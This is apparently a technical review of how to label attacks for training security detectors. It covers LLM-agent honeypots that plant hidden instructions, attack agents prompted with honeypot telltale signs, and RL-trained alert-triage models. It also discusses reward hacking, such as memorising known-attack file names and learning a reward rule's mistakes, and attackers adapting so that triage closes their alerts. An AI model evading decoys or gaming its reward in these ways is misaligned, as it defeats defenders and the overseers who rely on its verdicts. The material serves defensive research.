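Some attackers now use AI agents, in which a language model chooses the commands and software runs them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used deliberately vulnerable servers to look for such agents. They hid instructions in the servers' output that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would ignore. They classified a visitor that followed the instructions as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if its response times also fit a language model.

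The servers recorded 8.1 million attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones in data up to December 2025.

These counts are a minimum because they exclude agents that ignore the hidden instructions, as developers increasingly train models to do. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) adds that an attacker's use of AI often leaves no trace in telemetry. Labelling the other 16.6 million interactions "not AI" would repeat the mistake of labelling the 45 intruders "benign".

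Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built traps that don't depend on hidden instructions. In one, a fake service releases its passwords only after an agent describes a planned change in writing, and the wording helps to identify the model. The traps identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When agents were told to hide their identity, the model names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them. But the researchers ran these agents themselves, so accuracy on real attackers could be lower.

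Whether AI agents fall for decoys more easily than people do probably depends on their instructions. Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, reports that AI models often fell for decoys in research by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity. In Horizon3's paper, *Hacking the Hacker* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 noted that a target might be a honeypot and probed it anyway. But an attacker could add a list of the telltale signs of honeypots to an agent's prompt in minutes. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots with such a list in its prompt, compared with 19% without it.

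### Which attackers touch decoys

Honeypots on the internet mostly record automated scanning. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) imitated servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days. Some visitors tried to break in or install cryptocurrency-mining software, but most of the activity was automated programs looking for servers and listing their models. A detector trained on such data would learn from many examples of scans but very few of intruders who already have a password.

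This is the same selection effect as with caught intrusions, except that e(x) is now the chance that an attack touches a decoy. It is close to one for a program that scans every address, and close to zero for an intruder who logs in as an accountant and reads only her email. Automated attacks can also miss decoys. Han and colleagues point out that a script written for one known flaw sends only the request it needs.

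Decoys inside the network are still useful because they catch some intruders that other tools miss. An intruder with a valid password may match no signature and keep normal hours, yet still open a planted file because he doesn't know which files the staff use. In the earlier example, the companies' tools caught only four of 40 quiet intrusions. If decoys caught 10% of these intrusions independently of those tools, the expected number of labelled examples would rise from four to 7.6.

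The Tularosa experiment gives this some support. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic through a signature-based detector. The detector missed some attacks by the stealthier participants, but every participant who faced decoys had touched one.

### Tracing back from a decoy contact

Contact with a decoy can also lead to labels for earlier activity. Suppose that at 15:20 on a Thursday, the accountant's account opens the planted passwords.xlsx, and she tells an analyst that she didn't do it. The file server's log shows that the request came through the VPN. The VPN log shows that the session began at ten that morning from a rented server in Leeds, and that the same server had logged in on Tuesday. Web records from Monday show the accountant visiting a fake login page. The analyst can now label both Leeds logins "attack", although neither had triggered a detection rule.

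The analyst should label individual sessions rather than the whole account, because the accountant was also working from the office that week. Within a machine, a provenance graph can help connect the planted file to the processes that led to it. The search can only cover activity that was logged, and the analyst should leave records unlabelled if their role remains unclear.

Before using the case for training, the trainer should remove everything from 15:20 onwards. Otherwise the model could earn its reward by recognising the planted file's name instead of flagging the Leeds logins on the earlier evidence. This gives the model practice on quiet early activity, but only by intruders who later touched a decoy. Their first days may look much like those of intruders who never do. To find out, the trainer could test the model on intrusions discovered in some other way, such as through a report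 from an outsider.

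## Learning from incomplete and imperfect labels

Decoy contacts, caught intrusions and reports from outsiders all give a trainer a little activity that almost certainly belongs to attacks and a great deal that nobody has labelled. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on such data, with "positive" meaning "attack". Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, though a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Weak supervision instead combines the votes of imperfect rules into estimated labels.

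### Counting mistakes without benign labels

Suppose a company has 10,000 alerts, 100 of them from attacks, and its analysts have found 20 of the 100. A detector flags 120 alerts. Eighty are attacks, including 16 of the 20 known ones, and 40 are benign. If the company treats every unlabelled alert as benign, it gets the comparison with always answering "benign" the wrong way round:

| | Mistakes, counting unlabelled as benign | Real mistakes |
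|---|---|---|
| Detector | 4 missed + 104 false = 108 | 20 missed + 40 false = 60 |
| Always "benign" | 20 missed | 100 missed |

The real error rate can be estimated without benign labels. Let ℓ(f, +1) be the penalty for detector f's answer if the alert is an attack, and ℓ(f, −1) the penalty if it is benign. In the simplest case, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0. E_P, E_N and E_U are averages over attacks, benign alerts and all alerts together, and π is the base rate. The error rate is

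R = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

The company has no confirmed benign alerts, so it cannot compute E_N. But all alerts together are a mixture of attacks and benign alerts:

E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] = π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

Solving this for the last term and substituting gives

R = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] − π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)]

The detector misses 20% of the known attacks, finds 80% of them and flags 1.2% of all alerts. So R = 0.01 · 0.2 − 0.01 · 0.8 + 0.012 = 0.006, or 60 mistakes in 10,000 alerts. For always answering "benign", the formula gives 100. Both figures are right, although nobody has confirmed a single benign alert. (The average over all alerts has to include the 20 known attacks.)

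Some security papers leave out the correction. Dilworth and Gudla (2024), in *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity*, print the risk as E_P[ℓ(f, 1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)], with no π and nothing subtracted. With penalties of 0 and 1, this works out as

(1 − π) · (share of attacks missed + false positive rate) + π

Minimising it treats missing 1% of attacks as equal to wrongly flagging 1% of benign alerts. In the example, a detector could raise up to 99 false alerts for each extra attack it caught. At Axelsson's base rate of 20 in a million, it could raise almost 50,000.

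### When the estimated error falls below zero

If a neural network memorises the 20 known attacks and flags nothing else, it misses none of them and flags 0.2% of all alerts. Its estimated error is then 0 − 0.01 + 0.002 = −0.008, or minus 80 mistakes, although it actually misses 80 attacks.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found this problem in flexible models and proposed a correction. The last two terms of the formula together estimate how many benign alerts the detector wrongly flags, which cannot be less than zero. They therefore replace a negative value with zero:

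R = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + max(0, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)])

The memorising network's estimated error is now zero instead of minus 80. This is still wrong, but pushing the estimate lower has no benefit. If the difference drops below zero on a batch during training, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the uncorrected formula, the training error went below zero, and the network did worse on new digits than one trained on 100 labelled even and 50 labelled odd digits. With the correction, it did better than both. But about half the digits were even, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when positives are rare.

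### From the chance of a label to the chance of an attack

An older method corrects the classifier's output instead of its training. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, first train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled examples from unlabelled ones. Its output g(x) is the probability that an item with features x has a label. If every attack has the same chance c of getting a label, then g(x) = c · P(attack | x), and so

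P(attack | x) = g(x) / c

In the example, c is 20 out of 100, or 0.2. An alert with g = 0.15 therefore has a 75% chance of being an attack, and one with g = 0.002 has a 1% chance. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over labelled examples kept out of training. In a test on artificial data, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.1928, when the true value was 0.2.

This estimate of c assumes that every labelled attack can be identified with certainty from its features, an assumption Kiryo and colleagues call unrealistic. If known attacks typically look as much like benign activity as like attacks, g averages about 0.1 on them instead of 0.2. The company's estimate of c would then be half the true value, and every probability calculated from it would be doubled, so an alert with a 40% chance of being an attack would appear to have an 80% chance.

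Dividing by c also leaves the order of the alerts unchanged, so a team that investigates the 50 highest-scoring alerts each day would investigate the same 50 with or without the correction.

### Caught intrusions are not a random sample

Both methods assume that the labelled attacks are a random sample of all attacks. Elkan and Noto write that no progress is possible without some assumption about which positive examples get labels. But caught intrusions are not a random sample, because detection tools catch noisy intruders more often than quiet ones.

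Take the earlier example of 100 intrusions, of which the old tools caught 58, nearly all noisy. Detector A finds 59 of the 100 and detector B finds 72. Suppose each also raises 20 false alerts, and the companies somehow know that there were exactly 100 intrusions. The first formula for R then gives:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the 58 caught intrusions | 89% | 79% |
| Items flagged | 79 | 92 |
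| Estimated mistakes | 1 | 35 |
| Real mistakes | 61 | 48 |

The formula ranks detector A, the worse one, above detector B even with the correct base rate. The one warning sign is that A seems to find 89 intrusions with 79 flags, which implies about minus ten false alerts. The non-negative correction raises A's estimated mistakes to 11, still far fewer than B's.

Bekker and Davis describe weaker assumptions. One is that the chance of a label may vary with an attack's features, like e(x) in the earlier weighting of caught intrusions. Another is that labels are less likely the more an attack resembles benign activity. In that case, a classifier that separates labelled from unlabelled items still ranks them correctly by how likely they are to be attacks, and only its probabilities are wrong. But whether a SOC catches an attack depends on its tools as well as on how malicious the activity looks.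 Copying the password database is plainly malicious, yet it may go unlabelled because no detection rule covers it.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a test of whether the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. The test trains a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled items and assumes that the highest-scoring unlabelled items are the hidden positives, taking as many as the base rate implies. It combines these with the labelled items, repeatedly assigns labels at random within the combined group, and checks whether the real labelled items differ from the group more than the randomly chosen ones do. If the tools had caught 58 of 100 intrusions, the test would fill the other 42 places with the activity most similar to those 58. This would probably leave out most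 of the 36 quiet intrusions the tools missed, so the test could easily overlook the bias against quiet intrusions, which is the bias that matters most.

### A base rate that is tiny and unknown

The company has labelled 0.2% of its alerts as attacks. This share is the base rate of attacks, π, multiplied by the fraction of attacks that are labelled, c. It is consistent with a base rate of 1% and one attack in five labelled, or a base rate of 0.2% and every attack labelled. Bekker and Davis explain that estimating π from such data requires further assumptions.

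A wrong estimate can reverse the training. In *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama show that if the trainer uses an estimate π̂, the formula effectively minimises

(2π̂ − π) · (share of attacks missed) + (1 − π) · (false positive rate)

If π̂ is half of π, missing attacks doesn't change the estimated error, and if π̂ is lower still, missing them reduces it. For example, when π is 1%, a company that believes it has found every attack would set π̂ to 0.2%, which makes the first weight −0.6%. This matches Rad and colleagues' condition for noisy rewards, since training goes wrong once more than half the attacks are mislabelled.

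Overestimating π is safer than underestimating it. With π̂ at 2%, the weight is 3%, so each missed attack counts three times as much as it should. The detector will raise more false alerts, which many security teams would accept. Kiryo and colleagues found that underestimates did more harm than overestimates when they varied π by up to 20%, although the true rates were between 40% and 50%. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a small base rate needs an accurate estimate, which is hard to get when most attacks are hidden.

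Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) explain in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* that when attacks are rare, the loss term for known attacks shrinks almost to nothing and unlabelled data dominates the training, even if π is known. Their method uses focal loss, which multiplies each item's penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With γ = 2, an item at p = 0.99 keeps only 0.01% of its penalty, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%, so training concentrates on the hard cases. They report state-of-the-art results on imbalanced public datasets and also applied the method to misstatements in company accounts, but did not test it on intrusions.

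### Three rules and five logins

Weak supervision can train a model without individually labelled attacks. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which experts write labelling functions, short programs that label an item "attack" or "benign" or leave it unlabelled. Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, combines their labels into a probability that each item is an attack, and trains a model on those probabilities.

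Suppose two rules are right with probabilities a and b, whichever the true label is, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 · (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1) · (2b − 1)

Three rules form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, one rule flags logins from far away, another flags accounts that connect to many machines, and a third flags accounts that have just registered a new phone for login codes. A fourth rule, introduced later, flags logins outside working hours.

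| Login | Truth | Far away | Many machines | New phone | Odd hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from Leeds at 10 a.m., adds a phone and opens 40 machines | Attack | Benign | Attack | Attack | Benign |
| Administrator updates 40 machines | Benign | Benign | Attack | Benign | Benign |
| Employee buys a new phone | Benign | Benign | Benign | Attack | Benign |
| Intruder from Singapore at night, adds a phone and opens 40 machines | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
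| Ordinary login | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |

Any two of the first three rules agree on three of the five logins, so (2a − 1)² = 0.2, which gives each rule an estimated accuracy, a, of 72%. That is close to the actual 80%, given only five logins. A majority vote labels all five correctly.

If the team uses the odd-hours rule instead of the many-machines rule, the result is much worse. The far-away and odd-hours rules agree on every login, so the equations give both an accuracy of 100% and the new-phone rule only 60%, although all three are right 80% of the time. Both of the rules rated at 100% miss the intruder from Leeds, so that login gets the label "benign" with complete confidence. The new-phone rule catches the intruder, but disagreeing with the other two rules lowers its estimated accuracy.

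Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case with ten labeling functions. Five are copies of each other and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the good functions' at 50%. Snorkel can look for correlated functions without ground truth and allow for them, but this is likely to be harder for intrusions. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, all reasonable rules agree on nearly every login, and two rules that miss the same attack look almost the same as two independent ones.

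Rules should ideally abstain when they find no sign of an attack. If the far-away and odd-hours rules could only vote "attack" or abstain, they would abstain on the intruder from Leeds, and the new-phone rule would cast the only vote. The model trained on the combined labels might also correctly classify cases that the rules don't cover. In one medical example, all 33 labelling functions abstained on a sentence linking a drug to a disease, but the trained network still classified it correctly.

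### Tests on logs, web traffic and malware

Testing these methods requires the labels that are normally missing. Researchers often take a fully labelled dataset and hide some of its labels, but if they hide them at random, the methods' main assumption holds by design. Elkan and Noto used a harder test on protein records. They had already searched 4,906 unlabelled records by hand and found 348 positives. A SOC could check a sample of its alerts by hand in the same way, though this would take considerable effort.

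*A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) describes a two-stage detector for web traffic. A supervised classifier removes known attacks, and a positive-unlabelled classifier then searches the traffic that looked normal for unknown ones. Dilworth and Gudla describe a method for detecting cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. The method examines the server's responses as well as the requests, because blind scanning produces many requests that never succeed. This helps to separate successful attacks from attempts, which the supercomputing centre's records showed is often difficult.

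The strongest results on logs come from *PULL* (2023), in which Wittkopp, Scheinert and colleagues searched for the log lines that described computer failures. Their "positive" class is normal activity, made up of lines logged well away from any failure. Lines within seconds of a failure are unlabelled. The model gives each line an anomaly score, and training pushes the scores of normal lines towards zero and raises those of unlabelled lines. Unlabelled lines that also appear at normal times end up with low scores. A new model then trains on the previous model's smoothed scores, and the process repeats.

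The tests of PULL used about five million log lines from each of three supercomputers. On the Thunderbird machine, 2.85 million lines fell within ten seconds of an abnormal one, but only 226,287 (8%) were abnormal. PULL reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.9995 out of 1. On another machine, Spirit, its score fell from 0.997 to 0.87 with windows of 20 seconds on either side.

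The failures were real and experts had labelled them by hand, but they were not attacks. Wittkopp and colleagues also built the time windows from the true labels, so every abnormal line fell inside one. An undiscovered intrusion has no window, so PULL would learn to treat its records as normal. PULL would suit staged attacks better, since the attackers' log shows when each attack took place. Even then, it would probably give low scores to Windows commands that administrators also use every day.

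Firenze, the method from Amazon's cloud business that compared two versions of a domain-rating model, uses weak signals to test detectors rather than train them. Soman and colleagues call these signals markers. Each marker votes "malicious", "benign" or nothing, and Firenze takes the majority vote. One malware marker votes "malicious" if a program imports unusually few functions, as disguised programs often do. It never votes "benign", because plenty of malware imports many functions. Firenze then compares the average votes for the items that each detector ranks highest, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

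A test of the method used EMBER, a public dataset of real Windows programs, and two detectors trained on files from before December 2017. On labelled files from that month, the detectors were almost tied, with AUCs of 0.9981 and 0.9984. On unlabelled files from 2018, the second detector scored clearly higher. The markers' average vote for its 50,000 highest-ranked files was 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the first. Labelled files from 2018 confirmed that the second detector was better, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.917 for the first.

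In simulations, a single marker that was right more than 70% of the time and voted on more than half the items was usually enough to identify the better of two good detectors. But the simulations gave each marker one overall accuracy, so they did not test markers that are right about noisy attacks and wrong about quiet ones. Such markers could favour a detector with the same weakness.

### Estimated rewards in reinforcement learning

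These methods could provide a reward for alerts that have no label. In the example with c = 0.2, take an unlabelled alert with g = 0.15. According to Elkan and Noto, the probability that it is an attack even though nobody has labelled it is

w = (1 − c)/c · g/(1 − g) = 4 · 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.71

A trainer could therefore give the verdict "attack" a reward of 0.71 and "benign" a reward of 0.29.

With GRPO, this loses the information about how uncertain the estimate is. If half of the answers in a group are "attack", the advantages are +1 and −1 whether w is 0.71 or 0.51, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. One solution is to draw a random label each time the alert comes up, "attack" with probability w and "benign" otherwise, and reward answers that match it. The average advantage of "attack" in such a group is then 2w − 1, which is 0.42 when w is 0.71 and 0.02 when w is 0.51.

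The formula for R has a similar problem. It penalizes the detector for every alert flagged and compensates with a bonus for flagging known attacks. Like the other weights, this bonus has no effect in GRPO unless the trainer applies it after the comparison within each group. With 20 of 100 attacks labelled, each known attack should count ten times as much as an alert from the full set of 10,000. This weighting is the earlier correction for late labels, with c in place of F(a).

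A model trained on an estimated reward can also learn to exploit errors in the estimate. The digit experiment by Kiryo and colleagues comes close to showing this, since the network drove its estimated error below zero while getting worse at the real task. That network was an ordinary classifier, but reinforcement learning also optimises whatever reward it is given. A language model could memorise the file names in the 20 known attacks and get a high estimated score. Computing the estimate on known attacks kept out of training would reveal the memorising, but not a bias that all the known attacks share.

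Rewards from weak rules have the same problem. One of the markers that Soman and colleagues used for domains counts as a vote for "benign" if a domain has pointed to more than 50 internet addresses, as popular websites often do. If that vote were part of the reward, a model could learn to label every such domain benign, including those whose owners keep changing addresses to avoid being blocked. Soman and colleagues used their markers only to compare finished models, not to train them. A trainer who used such rules for the reward could keep some of that separation by testing the model with a second set of rules based on different evidence. If the reward kept rising while the score on the second set fell, the model would probably be learning the first set's mistakes.

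## Experiments that train models to triage alerts

In two experiments published in 2026, researchers treated labels as correct and did not apply the corrections for hidden attacks. At CrowdStrike, Khanna and colleagues rewarded a language model for matching analysts' verdicts on real detections. Canale rewarded a smaller model for matching the labels of his simulated company.

### Analysts' verdicts at CrowdStrike

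CrowdStrike calls an alert from its software on a customer's machine a "detection". Khanna and colleagues used detections that analysts had marked "malicious" or "benign", all from Windows machines. The training set held 388,336 detections from eight consecutive weeks. The validation set, used to choose settings, held 59,162 from the next two weeks, and the final test set held 42,686 from the week after that.

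For each detection, the model reads the command that started the program, the programs that launched it, how common the file is, the matching ATT&CK technique and any notes from CrowdStrike's threat hunters. It then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.

The researchers first had a program search for a better prompt. Next came self-training, in which the model learned from its own explanations that had led to the right verdict. GRPO followed, with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer that matched the analyst's verdict. Finally, they trained a second model to estimate how far to trust each verdict. On the test week, the stages compared as follows:

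| Training of the triage model | Accuracy | Benign detections recognised with high confidence | Malicious detections recognised with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt only | 66.1% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Prompt and self-training | 76.0% | 52.2% | 44.1% |
| Prompt and GRPO | 81.7% | 61.6% | 44.8% |
| All three | 82.6% | 64.8% | 53.0% |

GRPO without self-training produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. During the full run, the share of detections that the model judged correctly in all 16 attempts rose from about half to roughly three-quarters. The model still misjudged a small set in every attempt. These detections provide no training signal for GRPO, and the analyst may have mislabeled some of them.

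Khanna and colleagues also tried general-purpose models without training them on detections. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly classified 66.6% of a sample of 1,000 detections, including 97% of the benign ones but only 47% of the malicious ones. Newer models may do better, but they too would have to classify detections without being given this SOC's standards.

### A second model to estimate confidence

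A SOC that wants to close alerts automatically has to know which verdicts it can trust. When a model answers with a single word, the SOC can use the probability the model gave that word to judge how far to trust it. This doesn't work when the model reasons first, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion by the time the model writes its verdict. The probability is then close to 100% whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

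Khanna and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the same base model to read the detection, the reasoning and the verdict, and to answer "correct" or "incorrect". To create its training examples, they had the triage model judge each detection four times and compared each verdict with the analyst's. If the second model gives "correct" a probability of a and "incorrect" a probability of b, the estimated chance that the verdict is right is a / (a + b). Without this training, the copy gave nearly every verdict a score of about 0.73, so no threshold could separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

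The thresholds came from the analysts, who were comfortable with closing detections automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. For moving detections to the front of the queue, they wanted 99% to be malicious. Khanna and colleagues set both thresholds on the validation weeks and kept them for the test week. For comparison, they trained a "direct-label" model on the same data to give a verdict with no reasoning:

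| Setting, on the test week | Direct-label: precision | Direct-label: recall | Reasoning: precision | Reasoning: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, high confidence | 98.3% | 21.8% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Benign, medium confidence | 89.2% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 74.0% |
| Malicious, high confidence | 98.3% | 34.7% | 98.9% | 53.0% |
| Malicious, medium confidence | 98.1% | 45.7% | 92.5% | 82.2% |

The gain on malicious detections is convincing, because the reasoning system found more of them at a slightly higher precision. The gain on benign detections, from 21.8% to 64.8%, is much less convincing, because the reasoning system's benign precision had dropped from 98.0% on the validation weeks, while the direct-label model's had barely changed. At its medium setting, the direct-label model recognised 75.6% of benign detections with a precision of 89.2%, so reasoning shows no clear advantage in closing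 alerts when the two systems make about the same share of errors.

If six in ten test detections were malicious, as in the sample of 1,000, the reasoning system would have closed about 12,000 detections that week, some 1,100 of them malicious. The direct-label model would have closed about 3,800, with about 60 malicious ones among them. The same assumption gives a floor for the direct-label model's accuracy, using its recall at the lowest confidence setting:

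0.4 · 75.6% + 0.6 · 88.6% ≈ 83%

This is about the same as the reasoning system's 82.6%. Analysts can read and check the reasoning, which has some value, but the published figures don't show that the reasoning made the verdicts more accurate.

Khanna and colleagues recommend recalibrating the system regularly. Recalibration requires fresh verdicts from analysts, who no longer look at detections that the system closes. Without random audits of the closed detections, the thresholds could drift unnoticed.

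### What a model learns by matching analysts

The CrowdStrike labels cover only activity that the company's sensor had flagged, so the 53.0% is a share of the flagged malicious activity, not of all intrusions.

Self-training can also teach a model to justify an analyst's mistake, which is worse than learning a wrong label alone. When the model disagreed with the analyst about a detection, the researchers told it the analyst's verdict and asked for an analysis that reached it. They kept the analysis if another model judged that it read like independent work. If an analyst dismissed a real attack that the model had flagged, this procedure would have the model write a persuasive case for dismissing the attack and then learn from it.

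The labels may also be easier to predict than the task suggests. In an early trial, the prompt search produced prompts with fixed cut-offs, such as calling a detection benign if the file was common enough. These prompts scored 87.5% on validation without any change to the model, while the full training later peaked at 87.7%. Khanna and colleagues rejected the cut-offs as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, but the high score suggests that a few summary fields explain most verdicts. One of these fields is the percentage of detections confirmed as threats, so past verdicts are part of the evidence for new ones.

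*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports a possible loop of this sort. Ghifiardi and Rachman used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network, not a language model, and tested it on 74,909 alerts that analysts had judged. The category that the alerting software gives each alert predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). If the people who maintain the categories adjust them to fit past verdicts, a model rewarded for matching analysts may learn mainly to repeat the category. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend an audit to check for this. However, a simple statistical model that had the category among its seven inputs reached an AUC of only 0.798, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.995.

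### A reward that favours closing alerts

Canale's simulator knows which events belong to attacks, so its labels have none of these problems. He trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,208 alerts from ten simulated worlds. It first made one pass through them with the right answers supplied, which is ordinary supervised training. GRPO followed on 320 alerts, with eight answers to each. The model could call an alert malicious, send it to a person for review, or call it benign, which closes it:

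| The alert is | "Malicious" | "Needs review" | "Benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| A false alarm | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |

Smaller terms rewarded the model for citing events that belonged to the attack and penalised it for citing events that were not in the evidence.

Leaving those terms aside, suppose an alert is an attack with probability p. The average rewards for closing it and for sending it to review are

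closing: (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−1) = 1 − 2p

review: (1 − p) · 0 + p · 0.5 = 0.5p

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns more than sending it for review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means p < 0.4. A model that maximises this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, and few security teams would want that. Calling the alert malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which is more than review earns when p is above 0.5. Review is therefore the best choice only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5.

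A larger penalty for closing an attack lowers the threshold. If the penalty is c instead of 1, closing is worthwhile when the probability of an attack, p, is below 1 / (1.5 + c). For that threshold to be 2%, c would have to be 48.5.

When the training data included every attack type, GRPO still helped. Canale tested on 345 alerts from three new worlds, 186 of them from attacks. The untrained model wrongly closed 84.4% of the attack alerts, the supervised model 26.9%, and the model with GRPO 15.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, without extra training, wrongly closed 45.2% of them. The trained models closed about 97% of the false alarms, so the improvement didn't come from sending everything to review. Canale trained each of these models only once.

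### Attack types the model had not seen

Canale then removed from training the ten attack types that he had written after tuning his detection rules. Four of them set off alerts that reached the triage model, 83 in all. He started six GRPO runs from the same supervised model, and every one made it close more attacks:

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | New-type attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
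|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 34% | 86% | 99% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 14% | 57% | 95% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17% | 67% | 94% |
| GRPO with a price on drifting | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| GRPO, run 2 with penalty 5 | 14% | 43% | 96% |
| GRPO, run 3 with penalty 5 | 18% | 70% | 96% |

After GRPO, the model closed more alerts about both new and familiar attacks, so it did not trade skill on one for skill on the other. A second supervised pass led it to close fewer of both, with almost no increase in false alarms. But 56 of the 83 new-type alerts concern a single attack, the use of emergency access when there is no emergency. The supervised model closed 25 of those 56 after one pass and 10 after two, while the GRPO runs closed between 41 and 55. The result is therefore good evidence about this attack but weak evidence about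 the other three new ones.

Most of Canale's detectors had already done poorly on the same ten types. His hand-tuned rules, for example, found only 22% of these attacks, compared with 85% of the attacks they were tuned on. A triage model adds to these misses by discarding some attacks that a detector has already found.

Canale hypothesizes that GRPO taught the model the incentive in the reward table, and that the model gives its lowest estimates of p to attacks it has never seen. He could not check this because every answer includes a confidence of 0.9, which the model copied from the supervised examples. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 should have helped, because closing an alert is then the better choice only when p is below 15%. The share of new-type attacks that the model wrongly closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose slightly in the other.

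Part of the reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the eight answers to an attack alert are a mix of closures and reviews, there are only two different scores, and the advantages depend only on how many answers got each. A single closure then gets an advantage of about −2.5 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, while a single closure of a false alarm gets about +2.5. So among alerts that the model cannot tell apart, such groups push it towards closing whenever fewer than half are attacks, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty has an effect only when the model also answers "malicious" in some of the eight attempts.

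The experiment was small. Only groups with mixed scores were useful, and each run had just 18 to 39 of them out of 320. Canale suggests that GRPO may pull the model's rate of closing alerts towards a level that the reward favours, down from 27% in the first experiment and up from 11% for familiar attacks in the second, but the runs don't establish this.

Canale concludes that fixed rules should limit in advance which alerts a model may close. In his complete system, high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the fate of the remaining 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. The model with one supervised pass lost 15 of them, the GRPO model lost four, and the model with two supervised passes lost none. He also tested deliberate evasion, and attackers who adapted to a model's verdicts got some attacks closed.

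### What each reward could not see

| | CrowdStrike | Canale |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Analysts' verdicts | The simulator's own record |
| What earned the reward | Agreement with the analyst | The true verdict and the right evidence |
| Labelled alerts for training | 388,336 | 1,208 |
| Main source of error | Analysts' mistakes and habits | Unrealistic attacks and staff |
| Attacks that never appear | Those the sensor missed | Those nobody thought to simulate |
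| Separate test on new attack types | None reported | 83 alerts |

Both models learned only from alerts that an earlier detector had raised. Canale can count the attacks that the detector missed. In one two-day run, the detection stage found 39 of 73 attacks, so even a perfect triage model would have missed 34. CrowdStrike has no total count of attacks, but its data come from real attackers, software and office habits, including the week-to-week changes that reduced benign precision.

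CrowdStrike's test week may well have contained new kinds of attack, but Khanna and colleagues did not report results by attack type. Their figures therefore don't show whether a model trained on real verdicts also closes more alerts from unfamiliar attacks.

### Confidence on unfamiliar attacks

A threshold on confidence protects a SOC only if the model is less confident about attacks it wasn't trained on. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this on web requests in *Escalate or Close*. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, with ordinary supervised learning, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. One family was path traversal, in which the attacker requests files outside the website's own folder.

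The model's probabilities were well calibrated on the attack families in its training data, but were often far too low for path traversal, a family it had not seen. Across ten training runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of path traversal attacks a probability below 5%, on a scale that assumes equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. Kisielewicz and colleagues then let each model send up to 5% of harmless traffic to a slower and more careful check. ModernBERT sent on 50% to 81% of path traversal attacks when it had not trained on that family, and nearly all of them when it had.

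Confident mistakes on new attacks are therefore not limited to reinforcement learning. The spread between runs also resembles Canale's, and a company that trained only one model could have ended up with a good or a bad one. Jev and Clef, two commercial models that the researchers used without training them, forwarded at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. However, their developers have not disclosed the training data, which may have included these public attacks.

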